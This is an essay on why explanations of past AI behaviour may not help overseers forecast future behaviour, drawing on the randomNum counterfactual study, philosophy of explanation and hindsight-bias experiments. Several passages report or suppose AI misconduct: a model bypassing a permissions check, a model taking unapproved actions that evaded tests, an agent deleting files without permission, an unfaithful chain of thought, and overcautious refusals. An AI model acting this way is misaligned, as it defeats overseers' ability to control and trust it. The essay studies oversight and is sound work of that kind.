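# Why after-the-fact explanations of AI behavior may create false confidence in oversight

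## What is an after-the-fact explanation of AI behavior, and what do overseers use it for?

An after-the-fact explanation of AI behavior is an account of why an AI system did something, produced once people know what it did. Engineers write such accounts when a product misbehaves, companies publish them after incidents, and AI systems supply them on request. Many of the readers are overseers, the people who must decide whether to deploy, restrict, correct or stop an AI system, such as a developer's safety team, a regulator, or a hospital that has bought the system. Overseers who can explain what a system did may well feel that they understand it, and people who understand something usually expect to know what it will do next. A small programming mistake shows how to test whether that expectation holds for AI systems.

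Gemma-3-27B, a language model made by Google, misstated the range of a function while explaining a 50-line animation script. The function, randomNum(max, min), multiplies a random fraction between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down, and adds min. For randomNum(10, 2), the first two steps give a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 makes the range 2 to 11. Gemma's answer gave it as 2 to 9. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) sampled 30 answers to the same request and found that 26 misstated the range, typically after working through the arithmetic correctly.

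Several explanations fit those 26 answers. Gemma may be unable to do the sum, the rest of the script may get in the way, or the model may have a habit of not pointing out bugs. The names max and min, which suggest an upper and a lower limit, may also lead it to give the wrong range in its summary. The original answers don't show which explanation is right, but the explanations imply different results when someone changes the request. Neutral names should remove the error if the original names caused it, but should make no difference if Gemma cannot do the sum. With the parameters renamed a and b and the rest of the code unchanged, the error appeared in 1 of 30 answers.

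Such a changed version of the original situation is a counterfactual. Karvonen and colleagues' investigation included several more:

| Version of the request | Answers with the wrong range |
| --- | --- |
| Original names, max and min | 87% |
| a and b | 3% |
| max and offset | about 7% |
| multiplier and offset | about 10% |
| a and min | about 17% |
| range and offset | about 20% |
| upper and lower | about 57% |
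| Original function, rest of the script removed | about 93% |
| Original, with a comment on what max and min really do | about 73% |
| Original, with a request to find bugs | about 43% |

"It was misled by the names" was only a plausible explanation until these edits tested it, and it correctly predicted the effect of renaming. The error almost vanished when the names were max and offset, so it depends on the pair of names rather than on "max" alone. The surrounding script is not a cause, since the function on its own produced the error just as often. The investigation lists reluctance to mention bugs as a refuted hypothesis, but the request to find bugs halved the error rate, and a drop that large over 30 answers is unlikely to be chance. The names look like the main cause, but perhaps not the only one.

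### The parts of a model

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is. It picks one piece, adds it to the text and repeats. The pick is usually partly random, so the same request can produce different answers. This is why Karvonen and colleagues needed 30 answers to measure a rate. The text that goes in, called the prompt, includes the user's request and often other text, such as standing instructions from the company that runs the product.

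The model's rules for calculating are set by training, not written by a person. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model does well on a vast body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples that teaches the model a particular manner or skill. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, a grader scores them, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The developer knows the procedure that produced the model and can read every weight in it, but may still have no idea why the model misread a function.

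Many current systems write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. An agent is a model that works on its own through many steps toward a goal, using tools to run code, browse the web or send messages. An agent's overseer has to explain its actions as well as its text. Between reading its input and producing its output, a model computes internal activations, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes as long lists of numbers. The model computes new activations for each piece of text it processes, whereas its weights stay fixed after training.

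### Where explanations come from

The easiest way for an overseer to get an explanation is to ask the model why it gave an answer. The reply is called a self-explanation. Overseers also use the chain of thought to explain an answer afterwards, although the model writes it before answering. Either text can give the wrong cause. Karvonen and colleagues describe a small model, Qwen3-8B, that had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and its chain of thought gave the show's popularity as the reason. But the show was first in the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 answers.

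Other methods, from an older branch of research, score which inputs mattered. Much of that research concerns systems that make one decision at a time, such as whether to grant a loan. After the decision, a separate algorithm gives each input (income, age, time in the job) a number for its contribution. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, point out that this algorithm adds a second complex system to the first. Two runs of SHAP, a popular method, can identify different inputs as important for the same decision only because the runs started from different random numbers. A related technique looks for a change that would have reversed the outcome, such as $200 more in income, which is the same sort of counterfactual as the renamed parameters.

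Activation-reading tools turn a model's internal activity into labels or text that a person can read. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a handful of labeled features, an activation oracle answers questions about it, and a natural-language autoencoder writes a description of it. Karvonen and colleagues report that, in the randomNum case, a natural-language autoencoder produced the description "likely generating a random integer between min and max". This is a useful clue because it matches the wrong reading of the function, but the reader has to infer that the names caused the error.

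Human investigators can combine all of these with logs, code and training records, and can run new experiments. Companies have begun to formalize this work. In September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers how it tracks, investigates and discloses misbehavior by its models. AI is also taking over much of the work. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 designed the randomNum edits and wrote up the findings, as part of a wider study of whether explanations help predict behavior. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the agent's write-ups to be partly wrong, and rely only on the measured effect of each edit.

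### One action, a habit, or the training behind it

Explanations also differ in scope. The randomNum finding concerns one mistake on one script. A broader explanation would be that Gemma tends to rely on names over arithmetic, in which case we would expect it to also have trouble with a function called average that returns a median. The randomNum experiments did not test this broader explanation, which could be wrong even if the narrow one is right. Neither explains how Gemma's training produced this behavior.

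OpenAI had a case in which all three mattered. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The habit needed an explanation in a way that a single mention would not. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces it to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which the company had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors with creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses and 66.7 percent of goblin mentions. Its responses therefore averaged nearly eighty times as many goblin mentions as other responses. A feedback loop in training had also spread the habit to other modes.

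Each level of explanation supports different forecasts. An overseer who knows the disposition can expect more goblins, particularly from the Nerdy personality. One who also knows the training cause can expect that removing the reward, as OpenAI did, will weaken the habit in later models. But neither explanation identifies the odd habits that other rewards are now creating, so even a complete explanation of the goblins may not help an overseer foresee the next quirk.

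### The forecast inside an oversight decision

Some explanations only need to account for a past decision. Martens and colleagues list five purposes of explanation, including justifying a decision to the person it affects. A rejected loan applicant who asks why wants the true reason for that rejection, and an explanation that gives it is sufficient even if it can't be used to predict anything. The same is true of explanations used to decide who should pay for damage.

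Overseers' decisions are different, because they concern what the system will do from now on. The clearest example is the decision to release a system, which developers and researchers increasingly discuss in terms of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. "Safe to deploy" refers to future behavior. If a model did something alarming in testing and its developers conclude that a peculiarity of the test caused it, they are predicting that the model will not do the same where that peculiarity is absent.

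A decision to restrict an AI system also relies on a forecast. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both taking steps such as releasing models to selected partners first or slowing some releases. These steps make sense if the overseer expects that trouble is likely enough to justify them and that a small group of users will reveal it before it does much harm. In the same month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run would stay on hold until it had more evidence of alignment. OpenAI describes alignment as the work of making AI systems behave as intended and respond to human oversight.

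Retraining depends more on the explanation than other uses do, because the explanation determines what to change. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI paused internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods after it took unapproved actions that existing tests had not caught. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company afterward found its models were worse at remembering instructions over long sessions. OpenAI trained the model to remember them better, expecting this to improve its conduct, and reports that the retrained model stayed aligned for longer. If the diagnosis had been wrong, the retraining would have fixed something harmless and left the cause in place.

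Before it restored access, OpenAI also replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This check is sensible, but it covers only failures OpenAI already knew about. Resuming also carries the risk of failures nobody has seen, and OpenAI concedes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior. By September, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines for that documentation include investigations of past incidents, which makes the explanation of an old failure a formal premise in an argument about future risk.

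An overseer can rely less on explanations by limiting what the system can do. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that OpenAI had barred internet access for frontier training when it resumed training and internal use of its most advanced models in October. That decision also requires a forecast, but much of the forecast is about whether the barrier will hold, which engineers can test without knowing why a model behaves as it does.

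Readers can easily miss the forecast when an explanation describes a model's state of mind. Karvonen and colleagues give an example from a recent system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's testing and behavior. The developer states that the model viewed its bypass of a permissions check as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues observe that this reassures readers only because it suggests the model would not have bypassed the check if it had viewed doing so as illegitimate. That is a prediction about a situation that did not occur, and describing the model's view does not test it.

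If oversight decisions contain forecasts, overseers' confidence in those forecasts matters. Overseers are well calibrated when their stated confidence matches how often they are right. For example, an overseer who makes 100 forecasts about a model, each with 70 percent confidence, is well calibrated if 70 are right. Now suppose the overseer reads an explanation of the model's past behavior before each forecast, starts saying "90 percent sure", and is still right 70 times. The forecasts are as accurate as before, but the overseer will now approve things that someone who knew the real odds would have held back. This is false confidence in oversight, and an explanation can produce it even if every statement in it is true. If the explanations instead raise the number of correct forecasts to 90, the added confidence is justified.

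So the question is how much success at explaining past actions raises the probability of foreseeing new ones. Write E for the event that an overseer has explained a system's past action, and F for the event that the same overseer correctly forecasts what the system does in a new situation. The quantity of interest is

P(F | E) − P(F | not E),

the difference in foresight between overseers who have an explanation and otherwise similar overseers who do not. The comparison has to be fair. Someone who has merely read the record of what the system did can often guess a good deal, and the explanation earns credit only for what it adds to that baseline.

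The size of the difference depends on what counts as E. An explanation that satisfies its readers is much easier to get than one that has survived an experiment like the renaming of max and min. The difference also depends on F. After the renaming experiments, it is not hard to forecast Gemma's error rate under one more pair of names, but a release decision requires forecasting how a model will respond to requests nobody has tried, often when the model has been trained further since anyone last explained it.

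## If a past action can be explained, could it have been predicted?

The leading philosophical account of explanation in the mid-twentieth century implied that any event that can be explained could have been predicted. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) argued that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and the conditions that held at the time. One of their examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water, in which the mercury drops briefly and then rises. The conditions are that the thermometer is a glass tube containing mercury and that the water is hot. The laws are that glass and mercury both expand as they warm, mercury much more than glass, and that glass conducts heat poorly. The tube therefore widens before the heat reaches the mercury, which makes the mercury drop, and then the mercury expands and rises.

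The argument has the form

conditions C₁, …, Cₖ and laws L₁, …, Lᵣ; therefore, the event.

Deriving an event from general laws and earlier conditions counts as predicting it if done beforehand and explaining it if done afterwards. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation is fully adequate only if it could have been used to predict the event. Philosophers came to call this the symmetry thesis, or the thesis of structural identity. If it holds for AI systems, overseers who can explain past actions should be much better at predicting new ones.

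But Hempel and Oppenheim also pointed out that many everyday explanations fall short of their standard. People say that a car overturned because a tire blew out at high speed, yet nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone, because the explanation includes no laws and too few of the conditions. Explanations of AI behavior are usually of this kind. "The parameter names misled Gemma" may be true, but nobody could deduce from it that 26 of 30 answers would be wrong, rather than 10. So even if the symmetry thesis is correct, it doesn't show that overseers could have predicted an AI's behavior from the explanations they have.

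Hempel later restated the thesis as two claims. The first is that every adequate explanation could have been a prediction, at least a probable one. He defended it by arguing that an answer to "why did it happen?" must show that the event was to be expected. The second, which he left open, is that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. The standard counterexample to the second claim, which Salmon includes in a history of the debate, is a barometer. A sharp drop in its reading lets people predict a storm but doesn't explain it, because atmospheric conditions cause both. An overseer could likewise have a reliable warning sign of misbehavior without knowing why it works.

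### Scriven's objection

The philosopher Michael Scriven argued against Hempel's claim in a 1959 article in *Science*, using evolutionary biology as his example. Whether a species thrives depends on how well it fits its environment, and biologists cannot foresee how the environment will change. Once it has changed, they can often work out why one species survived and another died out. In *Randomness, Chaos, and the Predictability of Evolution*, Pence quotes Scriven's conclusion that evolutionary theory's achievement lies "in the tasks of explanation, not in those of prediction".

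Scriven also used the example of paresis, a brain disease. Only syphilis causes it, but few people with syphilis develop it. A doctor can explain a patient's paresis by the earlier syphilis, even though the doctor should have predicted beforehand that the patient would not develop it. Hempel replied that syphilis alone doesn't explain the paresis, just as buying a ticket doesn't explain winning a sweepstakes. This is a good reply to the question of why this patient developed paresis when most people with syphilis don't, but a weaker one to the question of what caused the disease. Overseers ask both kinds of question about AI. It may be clear what an agent misread even if nobody can say why it made the mistake on this run and not on the previous hundred.

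In another of Scriven's cases, a man kills his unfaithful wife out of jealousy. People could have known beforehand that he was jealous, but only the killing showed that he was jealous enough to kill. Hempel accepted this but held that the thesis survives because it is conditional: anyone who had known in advance how jealous he was could have predicted the killing. He called such explanations self-evidencing, meaning that the event provides essential evidence for its own explanation.

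A self-evidencing explanation can be well supported. Astronomers infer from dark lines in a star's spectrum that its atmosphere contains certain elements, and those elements explain the lines. The inference is strong because established theory connects each element with its lines. An explanation that attributes a patient's skin cancer to strong ultraviolet light is harder to support. Such light often causes no cancer, so the explanation must also assume that the patient was especially sensitive, and the cancer may be the only evidence of that. Hempel noted that a separate test for sensitivity would turn the explanation into a usable forecast.

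The same problem can arise with an AI agent. Suppose an agent deletes files without permission, and investigators conclude that its tendency to finish tasks outweighed its instruction to ask first. If the deletion is their only evidence that the tendency was that strong, their explanation may be true, but no one could have used it to predict the deletion. They need a measurement similar to the sensitivity test, such as how often the agent acts without asking when the task is less urgent.

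An action can be easier to explain than to predict, partly because the past leaves more evidence than the future does. Grünbaum argued in *Temporally-Asymmetric Principles, Parity between Explanation and Prediction, and Mechanism Versus Teleology* that systems that interact with their surroundings carry reliable signs only of past interactions, apart from recorded predictions and one other class of advance indicators. An investigator can check an agent's log to see which web page it read before it went wrong, but has no such record of the pages it will come across next week.

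### What survives of the two positions

Douglas writes in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* that most philosophers had given up the symmetry thesis by the late 1960s. Douglas does not want to revive it but thinks that philosophers went too far when they separated explanation from prediction. Douglas argues that a scientific explanation need not have been able to predict the event it explains, but it must help people make new predictions, which then test it. Kipling's story of how the leopard got its spots fails this requirement because nothing testable follows from it. The explanation of Gemma's error meets the requirement because it implied that neutral names would remove most of the errors.

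Cleland questions even this weaker link. In *Prediction and explanation in historical natural science*, she reports that scientists who study particular past events often accept a hypothesis without any successful prediction, and that the predictions they do make are typically too vague to settle much. This is a fair defense of explaining the past for its own sake, but overseers have to make decisions about an AI's future behavior, so Douglas's requirement suits them better.

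Scriven's point that people can know a cause without knowing a law also holds up, and Kitcher lists it among the major objections to Hempel's approach. In Scriven's example, someone's knee knocks a table, an ink bottle tips over, and the ink stains the carpet. Scriven argued that a caveman could explain the stain with as much certainty as a physicist. Hempel answered that the caveman might be assuming that any opaque liquid stains any cloth, and would then wrongly expect mercury to leave a stain. Whoever is right about the ink, the caveman can name the cause of that stain and still be wrong about what the next spill will do. An overseer who correctly explains one of an AI's mistakes can overgeneralize from it in the same way.

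Evolution has turned out to be partly predictable. Winther (2009), in *Prediction in Selectionist Evolutionary Theory*, argues that natural selection theory yields novel, risky and correct predictions, citing parallel changes in *E. coli* as one case. Pence's assessment is more mixed. In a decades-long laboratory experiment, one lineage of *E. coli* evolved the ability to feed on citrate. The researchers could thaw earlier generations and rerun their evolution, and billions of bacteria gave them a good sample of the possible outcomes. Biologists who study wild populations usually have small, unrepresentative samples, which makes their forecasts less reliable.

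The theory of natural selection applies in both the laboratory and the field, but only the laboratory allows so many repeated trials. An AI model in testing is like the frozen bacteria, since its developers can restart it from the same state as often as they like. Once the model is deployed to real users, its overseers are more like the field biologist.

### Fitting old data and forecasting new data

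Philosophers disagree about whether a theory gains more support from a fact it predicted than from a known fact it was built to accommodate. Douglas cites Collins (1994) for the view that only the relation between theory and evidence matters, not which came first, and White (2003) for the opposing view. Douglas sides with Peter Lipton, who attributed the advantage of prediction to the behavior of theorists, who can fudge a theory until it fits only if they already know the answer.

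Statisticians have a precise account of overfitting, which is what goes wrong with some theories that people adjust in this way. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober brought that account into the philosophical dispute in 2004. Any set of observations mixes a lasting pattern with chance variation. A theory with more adjustable parts can fit the pattern more closely, but it can also fit the chance variation, which will not repeat. Past a certain point, each added part improves the fit to old data and worsens the forecasts of new data.

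The statistician Hirotugu Akaike devised a correction for it:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L̂.

Here k is the number of adjustable quantities in the theory, and L̂ is the probability of the observed data under the theory when those quantities take their best-fitting values. A lower score means better expected forecasts. A closer fit raises L̂ and so lowers the score, while each adjustable quantity adds 2 to it.

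Suppose a model attempts five kinds of task 20 times each and breaks a rule 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 times, respectively. One investigator estimates a single rate of rule-breaking for all tasks, 50 percent. Another estimates a separate rate for each kind of task, from 40 to 60 percent, and may have a story about why the last kind leads to the most rule-breaking.

| Theory | k | ln L̂ | AIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
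| One rate for all tasks | 1 | −69.3 | 140.6 |
| A separate rate for each task | 5 | −68.3 | 146.6 |

The theory with five rates necessarily fits the past better, but its score is worse. The differences between tasks are small enough to be chance, and the story about temptation probably explains nothing. If the counts had been 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18, the theory with separate rates would have scored much better, at about 112.6 against 140.6 for a single rate. Akaike's correction can favor the more complex theory, but only when the extra detail improves the fit by more than the penalty for adding it.

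The formula has no term for when the data arrived, which supports the reply that old evidence can count in full if nobody adjusted the theory to fit it. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915, Einstein derived the right amount from general relativity. He had no adjustable quantity he could use to force the match, so the old observation was strong evidence for his theory. Similarly, if a safety team has a fixed account of a model's weaknesses and then finds that it fits an incident in last year's logs, the fit should count as evidence for the account even though the incident came first.

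Overseers rarely know how much an explanation was adjusted to fit the action, because a written explanation has no visible parameter count like Akaike's k. Its writers may have tried several other explanations first, or chosen freely among "it was confused", "it was overeager" and "it thought this was a test" until one fitted. A successful forecast is valuable partly because it reassures readers who cannot inspect that process. Akaike's correction also assumes that new data come from the same source as the old, so a good score is weak evidence about a model that its developer has since retrained or put to a different use.

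### What ten explained incidents are worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how far the two kinds of success can differ as evidence. Suppose an overseer starts with a 50 percent probability of understanding a system. An overseer who understands it finds a satisfying explanation for 95 percent of incidents. One who does not understand it still finds one for 90 percent, because plausible stories are easy to come by. Each explained incident then multiplies the odds of understanding by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. After ten explained incidents out of ten, the odds are

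(0.95/0.90)¹⁰ ≈ 1.72 to 1,

which is a probability of about 63 percent.

Now suppose that the overseer makes ten forecasts instead, starting again from 50 percent. Forecasts come true 70 percent of the time for someone who understands the system and 30 percent of the time for someone who does not. Seven hits and three misses give odds of

(0.70/0.30)⁷ × (0.30/0.70)³ ≈ 29.6 to 1,

or about 97 percent. A mediocre forecasting record is far stronger evidence here than a perfect record of explanation. The overseer would need about 63 explained incidents in a row to reach the same confidence.

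Failing to explain an incident is also informative. Someone who does not understand the system is twice as likely to fail (10 percent against 5), so one failure halves the odds that the overseer understands it. After nine explained incidents and one unexplained one, the probability that the overseer understands the system is about 45 percent, lower than at the start. A team that presents only the incidents it explained therefore leaves out its best evidence about whether it understands the system.

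The contrast depends heavily on the calculation's assumptions, which include that understanding is all or nothing and that the incidents are independent once we know whether the overseer understands the system. If all ten incidents are the same failure repeated, one explanation covers them all, and the probability rises only to about 51 percent. If the ten forecasts concern slight rewordings of one request, seven correct forecasts may provide little more evidence than one, and one would raise the probability to 70 percent.

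The 30 percent is the most questionable number. Many forecasts about AI systems are easy because the system nearly always does the ordinary thing. If someone with no understanding would be right 60 percent of the time, seven correct forecasts out of ten raise the probability only to about 55 percent, less than the ten explanations raised it. Forecasts are better evidence than explanations only when someone without understanding would often get them wrong.

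Explanations can become stronger evidence in the same way. Suppose an explanation counts only if it survives an experiment, such as renaming the parameters, and that overseers who understand the system produce one for 60 percent of incidents, while other overseers do so for 20 percent. A single success would then raise the probability that the overseers understand the system from 50 to 75 percent, a larger increase than ten untested explanations would produce. The calculation therefore shows that an explanation is poor evidence when someone without understanding could have produced one almost as easily, not that explanations are poor evidence in general.

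### Theories that fit every outcome

In *Your Strength as a Rationalist* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field of AI safety, argued that a theory's usefulness lies in what it cannot explain, because a theory that permits every outcome gives no reason to expect one over another. Suppose an overseer believes that training has made an AI model both cautious and eager to please. The overseer can attribute the refusal of a harmless request to caution, and compliance with a harmful one to eagerness to please. This theory can explain either action afterward, but it doesn't help predict what the model will do with the next request.

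The probabilities a theory assigns to all possible outcomes must add up to 100 percent, so it can make one outcome more likely only by making others less likely. An overseer whose theory would have fit either outcome equally well therefore can't count the actual outcome as a success for the theory.

Taken literally, though, the demand that a theory rule something out is too strict for systems that behave partly at random. The theory that the names misled Gemma doesn't rule out a correct answer, and 4 of the 30 original answers were correct. It is still a good theory, because it implies that errors are much more likely with one pair of names than with another. Such theories should be judged by how unequal the odds are and whether someone has stated them in advance. Broad theories can pass this test too. The theory of evolution, which critics have accused of being able to explain anything,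 implies that nobody will find human fossils alongside those of *Tyrannosaurus rex*, as Douglas points out. The overseer's theory would also improve if it specified which requests bring out caution and which bring out eagerness.

### Systems that have to be run

A more pessimistic argument holds that even a correct and specific theory may not help, because some systems are too complex to predict. *The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay aimed at researchers who study the inner workings of AI models, bases this argument on computational irreducibility. A system is computationally irreducible if no simplified model can skip its steps, so the only way to learn its future state is to let it run. Astronomers can calculate the Earth's position millions of years ahead without simulating every moment in between, so the solar system is reducible, at least for many purposes. The essay quotes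 the ecologist Beckage and colleagues, who argue that ecosystems are often irreducible. They add that people can often explain an ecosystem's behavior in hindsight by tracing the chain of interactions, but that this may not help them predict its future.

The essay argues that advanced AI systems will plausibly be irreducible too. If so, the most efficient way to predict what an agent will do in an environment is to run it in that exact environment, and a detailed map of its internal activity offers no shortcut. But the argument depends on comparing AI to biology, and the essay does not prove that any AI system is irreducible. The comparison also leaves out that a developer can copy a model and run it thirty times to predict what the original will do, which an ecologist cannot do with a forest. This method is weakest where the test differs from real use, for instance because real users or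 other software respond in ways that the test does not reproduce.

Irreducibility also allows rougher predictions. Nobody can predict which tree will fill a particular gap in a forest, but ecologists can roughly predict the mix of species. In a comment on the essay, a reader named Erik made the same point about AlphaZero, a game-playing program. People cannot know its moves without running it, but anyone who roughly knows how it works can predict that it will win. The essay accepts that rough models can support reliable predictions, but only on a limited range of questions.

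Pence illustrates the limits of prediction with Michael Doebeli and Iaroslav Ispolatov's simulations of evolution in populations where the value of a trait depends on how crowded the population is. They held the external environment constant, so any unpredictability had to come from the evolving population itself. The more traits that mattered, the more often evolution became chaotic, meaning that tiny initial differences eventually led to very different outcomes. With around 75 traits, chaos was almost certain. Two populations could evolve along nearly the same path for a long time before diverging sharply, even though natural selection drove every step. A biologist could therefore explain each step without being able to predict the outcome. Pence notes that chaos doesn't rule out every prediction, but a single forecast of where a population will end up is unlikely to be right.

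Small differences may also grow as AI agents work through thousands of steps, though a result about evolving populations cannot establish that. If they do, overseers should expect their forecasts to be more reliable over ten steps than over ten thousand, and more reliable for average rates than for particular actions. But some of the questions that matter most to overseers sound general and can still depend on a single action. AlphaZero can win a game through many different sequences of moves, while one rare action among millions could determine whether an AI system ever does serious harm.

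## Does knowing what happened make people overrate their foresight?

Even when nobody could have predicted what an AI system did, overseers may later believe they could have. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, define it as people's tendency to see an event as more predictable once they know how it turned out, and count more than 800 scholarly papers on it. The most relevant experiments did not involve AI, but they put people in much the same position as an overseer after an incident. Participants read about a situation, learned how it ended, and judged how likely that ending had been.

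### The war with the Gurkhas

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Baruch Fischhoff (1975, reprinted 2003) gave students a passage of about 150 words on a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The facts pointed both ways. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the mountains suited their raids. The older British commanders were used to war on the plains, British troops suffered from heat and cold, and British officers learned caution only after serious setbacks. The students then assigned probabilities totaling 100 percent to four possible outcomes.

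One group of 20 students read only the passage. Four more groups of 20 read the same passage plus a sentence stating the outcome, and each of these groups got a different outcome. The British actually won, so three of the four groups read something false. These are the average probabilities each group gave:

| Outcome the group read | British victory | Gurkha victory | Stalemate, no settlement | Stalemate, settlement |
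| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33.8% | 21.3% | 32.3% | 12.3% |
| British victory | 57.2% | 14.3% | 15.3% | 13.4% |
| Gurkha victory | 30.3% | 38.4% | 20.4% | 10.5% |
| Stalemate, no settlement | 25.7% | 17.0% | 48.0% | 9.9% |
| Stalemate, settlement | 33.0% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 27.0% |

Every group that read an outcome thought it was more likely than the first group did. Fischhoff ran six experiments of this kind, which also used one passage about a near-riot in Atlanta and two about psychotherapy patients. In all 24 comparisons, people who had read an outcome assigned it a higher probability than people who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average and by as much as 23.4. Reading an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it, and the increase was largest for unlikely outcomes.

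Fischhoff called this tendency creeping determinism, to distinguish it from the conscious belief that whatever happens has to happen. In the experiments, only 2.1 percent of the people who had read an outcome went as far as giving it a probability of 100 percent.

Reading the outcome also changed which facts seemed important to the students. On a seven-point scale, they rated the relevance of the officers' belated caution at 4.28 on average if they had read no outcome, 5.78 if they had read that the British won and 4.11 if they had read that the Gurkhas won. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote of Pearl Harbor that a signal is always crystal clear after the event. Similarly, someone who reads an AI agent's log after the agent has deleted the wrong files will find the line that mattered, but that line may have looked like hundreds of others at the time.

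### Trying to ignore the outcome

In a second experiment, Fischhoff gave 80 students passages with outcomes and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. They still gave 13 of the 16 outcomes higher probabilities than people who had read no outcome. The average rise was 9.2 points, not significantly less than the original 10.8. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how students elsewhere, who had not known the outcome, had answered. Their guesses were also too high for the outcomes they had read, by 8.7 points on average. So people had trouble setting the outcome aside when judging both their own foresight and other people's.

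The Gurkha passage is the most famous of the four, but in the second experiment it gave the weakest result. The probabilities of its four outcomes rose by only about 1 point on average, and two of them fell. Fischhoff attributed this to sampling error.

Memory has a similar bias. Just before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened, and underestimated those they had given to events they believed had not. Many events they had rated as extremely unlikely did happen, but they remembered almost no such surprises.

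Misremembering a forecast can hide its flaws. Suppose an overseer gives each of ten possible failures a 20 percent chance, and five of them happen. The forecasts were too low overall and didn't distinguish the failures that happened from those that didn't. If the overseer later remembers having said 45 percent for the five that happened and 15 percent for the others, the forecasts seem closer to what happened, and the overseer seems to have had a fair idea of which failures were coming. Fischhoff argued that people who underestimate how much the past surprised them put their theories to "inordinately weak tests" and so find little reason to change them.

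### Learning from an outcome

People are often right to raise a probability after they learn an outcome. Fischhoff gives the example of a judge who has seen four similar wars between the British and the Gurkhas, two of which the Gurkhas won. If the judge then learns that the Gurkhas won a fifth, they have won three out of five, so the judge can reasonably raise the probability of a Gurkha victory from 50 percent to about 60. The judge may also learn about causes, for instance that the climate hurt the British more than it had seemed to.

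The same arithmetic can justify a large rise. Suppose a student thinks that the British would win 33.8 percent of such wars, and that this estimate deserves as much weight as two past cases. News of one British victory should raise it to

(2 × 0.338 + 1) / 3 ≈ 0.56,

or 56 percent. The students who had read of a British victory said 57.2. If they took the question to be about wars of this kind in general, their answers may have been perfectly sensible, and the first experiment alone cannot rule that out. The second and third experiments are better evidence of bias. What someone would have said without the outcome does not depend on the outcome, and neither does what other students actually said.

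Roese and Vohs distinguish learning from bias by how people use their knowledge of an outcome. That knowledge is useful for present and future plans, but misleading in judgments about what someone could have known earlier. An overseer who finds that an agent has deleted files without permission is right to think it may do so again, but wrong to conclude from the deletion alone that the team should have predicted it.

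Learning and bias can also occur together. *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study by Groß and colleagues in which people estimated countries' populations and then learned some of the true figures. Afterwards, they remembered their estimates as closer to the truth than they had been. According to Kreis and colleagues, this happened even when people had learned the figures only for other countries, and their estimates for new countries also improved. However, the population figures were true and gave a good idea of the range that other countries would fall in. An explanation of a single AI incident may be false, and even a true one may not apply to the next incident.

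### Forecasting a repeat

Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), in *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, came closer to an overseer's problem by asking people about future results. Participants read descriptions of scientific experiments. Some learned the result and judged how likely the experiment was to produce it again. Others considered the same result only as a possibility and judged how likely a repeat would be if it occurred. Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023), in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, report that the participants who knew the result found it less surprising and thought it more likely to recur.

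This design largely rules out the explanation that people were simply learning from the outcome. Both groups considered the same result when they judged the repeat trial, but one was told it had happened and the other was asked to suppose it had. Both could draw the same inferences from it about the repeat trial, so consistent judges would have given the same answer in either group.

Researchers could run an equivalent experiment for AI by asking some overseers, "If this agent deletes the files, how likely is it to do so again in the same situation?" and asking others how likely a repeat is after the agent has deleted them. Slovic and Fischhoff's result suggests that the second group would give higher answers. Developers can often check the actual likelihood by running the agent again, as Karvonen and colleagues did when they sampled Gemma's answer 30 times, but they may be unable to recreate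 an incident that involved real users and live websites.

### Replications

*Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) replicated both kinds of experiment and found the bias in both. In the replication of Fischhoff's experiment asking people to ignore the outcome, the average effect was d = 0.60, with 890 participants. In the replication asking people to forecast whether a result would repeat, it was d = 0.40, with 608 participants.

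The statistic d is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures the typical spread of answers within a group. If knowing the outcome had no effect and we picked one person at random from each group, the person who knew the outcome would give the higher probability half the time. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.60 raises this to about 66 percent, and a d of 0.40 to about 61 percent. These effects are moderate, so many people who know the outcome will still give lower probabilities than people who don't.

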